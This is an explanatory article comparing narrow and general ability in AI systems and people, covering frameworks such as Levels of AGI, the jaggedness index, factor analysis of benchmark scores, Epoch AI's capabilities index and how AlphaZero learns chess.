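# Narrow and general capability in machines and people

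## What narrow and general ability mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is built and trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Comparisons of machines with people often start from the simple contrast that machines do one thing extremely well while people do many things passably. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes existing AI systems as amazing at what they do but "practically useless if they stray outside their lanes".

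Chess is the standard example. Stockfish, a free chess engine, takes a position and returns a move. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and on the fastest machines it can search over 500 million positions per second. An ordinary adult who knows the rules will lose to it, but can cook a meal, find the way across an unfamiliar town, calm an upset child and learn a new card game in an evening. Stockfish can do none of these things, even on faster hardware.

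### Breadth and depth

The contrast between narrow and general ability conflates two quantities, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system or person does one task compared with the best known performance. Breadth is the range of tasks a system or person can do to a stated standard.

A widely used version of this distinction comes from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to grade progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). It calls depth "performance" and breadth "generality", and grades performance against people. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Above the lowest level, the comparison group contains only adults who have the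 skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults. By this standard, arguably very few people would count as "Competent" across most cognitive tasks, since hardly anyone is as good as the typical accountant, translator and programmer at once.

Breadth of ability can be measured only against a set standard of performance. An adult can do an enormous number of tasks about as well as a beginner, but she may do only her own job, or nothing at all, better than nine in ten skilled practitioners. A language model's breadth also shrinks as the standard rises, although the tasks it can no longer do well enough differ from a person's.

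Knowing a system's breadth does not settle its depth, as the following cases show.

| Case | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | One game and a close variant | Beyond every human player |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | One scientific problem and some neighboring ones | Superhuman, by Morris and colleagues' grading |
| Leading language model, late 2026 | Very wide across text, images and code | Expert or better at some tasks, with lapses at some easy ones |
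| Median adult | Very wide, physical and social tasks included | Modest at most tasks beside a specialist |
| Human specialist (a chess grandmaster) | About as wide as the median adult's | Near the human limit in one field, ordinary in most others |

The grandmaster has great depth in one field and keeps the breadth of an ordinary adult. Narrowness does not guarantee depth. Morris and colleagues class both Stockfish and SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971, as narrow, but they place SHRDLU at the "Emerging" level.

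AlphaFold is harder to place than the table suggests. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and Morris and colleagues count it as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, classes the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Both classifications are defensible, which suggests that a two-way split is too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism of Morris and colleagues. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality, the highest of which requires the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

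### Shallow compared with whom

Human ability may be broad, but whether it is shallow depends on what it is compared with. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is clearly not good at chess compared with the best computers. In their view, he is much better than most humans, but humans in general are bad at chess.

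This departs a little from ordinary usage, in which "good at chess" means good for a person, but it separates two gaps that the usual contrast merges. The median adult plays far worse than Magnus Carlsen, who plays far worse than a free chess program. Years of practice can bring someone closer to a human expert, but no one has reached the level of a modern engine through practice. Serious players also have plenty of room to improve. When the research group Epoch AI gave a sample of hard chess puzzles to players rated mostly between 1700 and 2400, the two best solved 75%.

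Arithmetic is a simpler example of the same thing. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that unveils a "human-level" AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913. The company defends the AI by saying that most people cannot do it either. Nobody thinks less of people for being unable to do a multiplication that a pocket calculator can do.

### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" causes more trouble than "shallow", because writers use it for at least three different abilities.

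General ability can mean the ability to do many tasks now. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A tester can measure this kind of ability by setting many tasks and counting the successes, but people disagree about how well a system must do a task to succeed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and handle more than text. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general enough in the relevant sense.

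Learning many tasks is a different ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. No one is born knowing chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer a general ability to learn that they could have applied to something else. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its designers did much of the relevant thinking. Chollet therefore measures learning efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much the new tasks differ from the old.

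Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can generalize from what they have learned. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs shows "local" generalization when it sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. A robot with "broad" generalization could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. "Extreme" generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019, Chollet wrote that only living things had shown it.

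Doing and learning can rank the same pair in opposite orders. A young child learns fast and can do rather little; an adult can do far more, largely through experience. The child comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives "general" its widest meaning: doing well across all computable environments. In their set-up an agent acts, and an environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, with total reward capped at 1. The agent's score is a weighted sum:

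Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every computable environment that stays within the cap. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more, though every environment has some weight.

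Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does badly on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue earns next to nothing anywhere else. *Universal Intelligence* ranks it below a trivial agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. No one can compute the score exactly, since K is uncomputable, and its value is mostly as a definition. The plainer illustration in the same work is a change to the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers stepped in. (Stockfish does play one variant, Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting position, but only because its developers provided for it.)

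Neither people nor machines come close to universal intelligence, which has led to a dispute about whether human intelligence should be called "general". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, say it should not. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we overlook the rest because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, which leave them with "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

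That answer is right about universality, but it is a weaker objection to the everyday idea of general intelligence, which requires only a range as wide as the human one. Chollet accepts this restriction when he takes human cognition as his reference and calls the result general "in a limited sense". In this sense, general intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the range of tasks that people can.

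### How a model gets its abilities

A trained model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had about 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, and nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand.

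For a language model, most of this happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where the model should rate "deserved" as likely and "apocalypse" as very unlikely. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable, and the process repeats across a vast body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Because the text covers nearly every subject people write about, the model learns something about nearly all of them.

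Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, its attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For a chatbot, the score may come from people who choose the better of two replies. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic test, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof or a program passes its tests. Such a score is a checkable reward, which researchers usually call a "verifiable reward". Metz (2026) points out in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that the method works less well in fields like creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad are harder to define.

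### From single-purpose systems to uneven general ones

According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted machines with something like human general intelligence. The field mostly produced narrow systems instead. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them, and researchers took on such tasks one at a time. Chollet suggests they did this because only in a narrow setting could they state a goal precisely enough to measure progress toward it. Deep Blue played chess and AlphaGo played Go. AlphaZero taught itself several games, but all of them were board games. Engineers generally had to rework a system if its task changed even slightly.

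This began to change around 2020, when GPT-3 showed that one pretrained model could attempt many kinds of task from written instructions. ChatGPT introduced the public to such systems in 2022. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues still rated the leading chatbots only "Emerging" as general systems. They found the chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

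That rating is now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Systems that do this and also draft letters, read charts and translate are not narrow in the ordinary sense. Their characteristic weakness is that they are uneven. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named this "jagged intelligence" in 2024 and contrasted it with people, whose abilities tend to rise together from birth to adulthood. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the failures are local and hard to see, since a model may answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly with equal confidence. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants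 with some tasks and hurt their work on others that looked alike.

Bengio and colleagues adopted the word "jagged" in February 2026. Their examples of failure were miscounted objects in pictures, poor spatial reasoning and, in longer pieces of work, trouble recovering from simple mistakes. By November, the first two had become occasional lapses for the best models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, each of which at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when a model had to answer four closely related questions correctly four times each. Miscounted objects and misjudged positions and directions in images still made up over half of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The test did not cover longer pieces of work.

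People also made mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the 136 originals behind the variants correctly, even though that set included only questions that at least three of four volunteers had solved. But the categories that were hard for people differed from those that were hard for models. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people, but models are among their least accurate there. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Because the researchers wrote every candidate question to make models fail, the comparison can show only which categories are harder for people and which are harder for models, not which group is better overall.

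## How breadth and depth are measured

Depth is easier to measure than breadth because it involves only one task. To measure breadth, a tester has to choose a list of tasks, set a standard and decide how to combine the scores.

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that these choices are unavoidable, because a system is general only in relation to some stated mix of tasks. One of Majumdar's formulas averages a system's performance over the mix, and another gives the highest standard that the system meets on all but a small, preset share of the tasks. Suppose a model scores 100 on nineteen tasks and 10 on a twentieth. Its average is 95.5. It meets a standard of 100 if the tester tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, but only 10 if the tester tolerates failure on 1%. A different list of tasks could change all of these numbers. Universal intelligence doesn't require choosing a list,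 but nobody can compute it.

### The jaggedness index

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a single number for how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by converting the model's score on each task into a distance from the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human mean and σ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the mean. A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The next step clips extreme values: with a limit C of 3, anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values z′ across all N tasks:

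J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

where z̄′ is their average. J is 0 when a model stands equally far above or below people at every task, and it cannot exceed C. A system that is equally hopeless at everything also has a J of 0, so the index has to be read together with the average.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two of Google's Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a high-school mathematics contest with 15 hard questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

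| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1, % correct | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | 75 |
| z in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| z in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.96 points above the human mean in mathematics, and 6.96 divided by 3.5 is 1.99. Its puzzle score was 23.2 points below the mean, which gives −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two values, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks but improved much more on the puzzles, so the gap narrowed and J fell to 0.91.

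The numbers in the example show how much J depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. The example is only an illustration, and the paper leaves real measurements to later research.

The human comparison group is one such choice. People who sit the AIME have already done well in an earlier contest, so the mathematics baseline is a group of experts, while the puzzle baseline is a general sample. Ordinary adults would solve few AIME questions, so if they were the mathematics baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z in mathematics would almost certainly reach the limit of 3, and J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. Majumdar objects more broadly that "human level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools.

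The list of tasks matters just as much. If the profile had nine tests like AIME and one like ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would drop to 0.90, about the same as its successor's. Morris and colleagues discuss three sources for the list: theories of human cognition, which have ten to twenty top-level categories; catalogs of practical skills, one of which has about 14,000 entries; and records of what people use AI for. Each would produce a different index. The tests' ceilings also distort the result. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a z of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning. Its J would therefore be 0.47, even though neither test could detect a weakness.

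Clipping keeps one enormous lead from outweighing every other task, and it avoids the infinite values that could arise from tasks no human can do. But it also hides how large a superhuman lead is. If ordinary adults are the baseline, Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish both get a 3 for chess. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to 2.3, which Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached in mathematics. Morris and colleagues also mention a different method, based on medians, that is less affected by outliers.

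Finally, the human profile is smooth by definition, because the scale sets the average person's z to 0 on every task. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individuals are uneven too, and the same formula can measure how uneven. If people's skills at two tests were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about one person in five would have a J of 0.91 or more, and about one in thirty would have 1.50 or more. So on these two tests, Gemini 3 Pro is no more uneven than many people. The index works best for tracking one family of models over time, with the tasks and the human group held fixed.

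### Scoring separate abilities

A profile of separate abilities keeps detail that a single index loses. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 represents the level of a well-educated adult.

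| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that learned routines cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
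| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling quickly and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, comparing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now history. As of August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed no later model.

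The definition leaves out movement and touch. It also leaves out professional know-how, so the total is not a forecast of which jobs AI could take over. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but they give a category that includes reaction time and speed with a mouse pointer the same weight as reasoning.

Adding up the points also lets strengths make up for gaps. GPT-5 gets 57 points with none for storing new memories, while a person who could form no lasting memories would be severely disabled. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize imbalance:

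AGIₚ = [ (1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

where the sᵢ are the scores for n abilities. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the average is 50 at p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0 and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.)

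The objection to plain averages is sound, but the new percentages depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the whole result zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5's result at p = 0 is then 16%, but it would be nearly 40% with a floor of 1%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the percentages come from unrelated scales.

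Google DeepMind has since designed a more demanding procedure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, but want testers to record it separately.

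In this procedure, testers give each system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an outside party checks the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, and the system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these people it beats. This fixes the mismatch in the Gemini example, where each test had a different kind of human baseline. Burnell and colleagues also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they accept that the result depends partly on the harness, the software around the model.

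So far the framework has only profiles of three hypothetical systems, with no scores for real ones. Good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

Requiring a system to beat the median person on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it seems. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would meet it. The actual share is higher because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

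### How factor analysis works

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. The invented scores below show the idea.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Average |
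|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Every pair of tests here has a correlation of 0.7. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Because the three tests are equally correlated, they get equal weights, and the best sum amounts to the plain average. When K tests all correlate at r, and r is positive, this first component accounts for a share of the variation equal to

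(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

which for the table is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80%. The other 20% is the difference between A, B and C, who have the same average but different strengths.

Without D and E, every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5, and the average explains none of the differences in test scores because it is 60 for A, B and C alike. The common factor came from putting people of very different overall levels into one sample, and the same thing can happen with AI models.

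### The common factor in people and in models

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, lies behind them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of such test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. Independently designed sets of tests yield almost the same *g*, and *g* predicts school and job performance well.

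Researchers have since applied the method to AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one and took this as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Krakauer used a small group of models with complete results on five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including video and computer use.

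| Source | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on people, as summarized by Krakauer | Many samples | Many sets | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 models | 5 | 77% |
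| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About half |

The factor is usually larger for models than for people, but this doesn't show that models are more general. The models in these samples were released over years of rapid progress, so old ones do badly at everything and new ones do well at everything, like A and E in the invented table. Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks, warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

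Krakauer tested for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, so progress over time accounts for part of the factor but not most of it. However, fitting a line over time does not remove the difference between large and small models released in the same month.

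One of Krakauer's less secure results comes from splitting the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. That would fit with developers beginning to specialize, but Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish it.

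He also removed the common factor and examined the remaining correlations, most of which were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as evidence that the general factor masks more specialized groups of abilities. But the average would be around −0.25 whether or not such groups existed, because subtracting a factor on which five tests have nearly equal weight makes each model's remainders add up to about zero. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two partly separate skills.

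Burnell also led the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting text). The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates test questions by the abilities they require, attributes such conflicting results to using the method without meeting its conditions. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests diverse enough to cover human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI.

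### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical procedure estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the available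 scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This allows comparisons between two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their results. It also gives a long record of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

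The formula assumes that a model with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the subject. Real models depart from this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have consistently done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general score would predict, although the mathematics gap may be closing. To show such differences, Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a score of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks.

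The index therefore doesn't measure breadth and depth separately. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Stockfish has no score because a model needs results on at least four of the benchmarks to receive one.

People are also hard to place on the scale. Difficulty in the index means difficulty for AI models, and Kelly and colleagues found that the categories hardest for models tended to be easier for people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab still added human groups to an earlier version of the scale, but cautioned that a model at its "Domain Expert" level matches experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended tests, not their general abilities. The lab planned to add further dimensions.

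### General ability or shared training

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and they rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them.

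Psychologists have argued over *g* in similar terms for more than a century. Some, like Spearman, treat it as a real cause, such as mental energy or the efficiency of the brain. Others accept that test scores correlate but deny that *g* is the cause. In one account, every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. In another, abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when better reading makes it easier to learn mathematics.

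AI models' scores on different tests also rise together for reasons specific to AI. The models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, most share the same basic design, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Model size is another reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest factor in the 2023 study, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights. But this correlation doesn't show whether models have one general ability or many separate ones, since a bigger model could have more of either.

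Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the factor indicates general intelligence or general achievement. Krakauer reports that they favored achievement because the results resembled learned knowledge much more than the ability to reason about new problems. Chollet makes the same distinction, between skill and the capacity to acquire it, and benchmark scores mostly measure skill.

The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data is a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the component's joking name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI does not rely heavily on this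 result because the component is only borderline significant.

A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favor a deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what the models have trained on, so they cannot be sure which abilities are unusual. For now, the factor is good grounds for predicting that a model that leads on several benchmarks will do well on a similar one, but not for concluding that one general ability produces all the scores.

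A strong common factor also does not mean that a model's abilities are even. Factor analysis works only on differences between test-takers. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for storing new memories, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with other scores and the test drops out of the analysis. A single factor could therefore explain nearly all the differences among models even if every model lacked an ability that almost all people have.

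## How single-purpose systems surpass people

Single-purpose systems such as Stockfish surpass people because their tasks have a few features that most human tasks lack.

### The conditions for superhuman depth

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis lists three things Google DeepMind looks for in a problem: too many possible solutions to check one by one, a clear objective, such as winning a game, and either enough data to learn from or a simulator that can generate more.

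The first of these explains why a problem is hard, and the other two explain why a machine can get very good at it. With a clear objective, a computer can score each attempt exactly and immediately, without human judgment. Checkable rewards in language models work the same way. A fast simulator lets the computer try again immediately, so it can practice far more than a person could in a lifetime. Calming an upset child meets neither condition, because there is no exact score for it and no simulator of children is good enough, so every attempt takes real time.

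A system can surpass people without practice, as the chess program Stockfish did with exact rules, expert knowledge and speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Stockfish of that time worked. Stockfish judged a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It looked ahead through about 70 million positions per second, skipping any line of play provably worse than one it had already found. For endgames with six or fewer pieces, it looked up the best move in a table.

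Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had to learn which moves were worth considering. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), AlphaGo learned first from 160,000 games between human experts and then from tens of millions of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games.

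### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The other is a value, v, that predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move, AlphaZero combines the network with a search. In training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the way. At each position s in a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest total:

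Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a. P(s, a) is the network's initial estimate of the probability of that move. N(s) is the number of times the search has tried a move from position s, and N(s, a) is the number of times that move was a. The second part of the sum is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. C(s) sets the size of the bonus. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) uses the same constants as DeepMind's AlphaZero, and with them C(s) starts at 1.25 and rises only to 1.29 after 800 simulations.

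Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, with values rescaled from 0 to 1. Move A has a first guess of 0.5, 80 tries and an average value of 0.55. Move B has a first guess of 0.1, four tries and an average of 0.50. Adding each move's bonus to its average gives A a total of 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63 and B a total of 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The search tries B next, despite its slightly lower average, because B has had so few tries. If B still averages 0.50 after five more, its bonus will have shrunk enough to put A narrowly ahead.

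When the simulations end, the program chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. In matches it plays the most-tried move. In training it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its count, which makes the games more varied. The counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess because they include the results of looking ahead.

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules determine a result, z. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce an error:

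error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities, p, differ from π, the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The third penalizes large weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The improved network then guides the search in later games, which produces better moves for the network to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

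*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) points out that AlphaZero, which DeepMind described as learning from a blank slate, could not have learned the rules or the idea of tree search for itself. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, overcame the first of these limits by learning its own model of how each game works. It matched the earlier programs' superhuman play, although it still needed the real game to practice on.

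### Forty-four million games

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and then had it play a 100-game match against a leading program in each.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
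| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60, 0, 40 |

The final version of the AlphaZero paper changed the Go figures to 140 million games and 13 days (Yamashita, 2019, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*).

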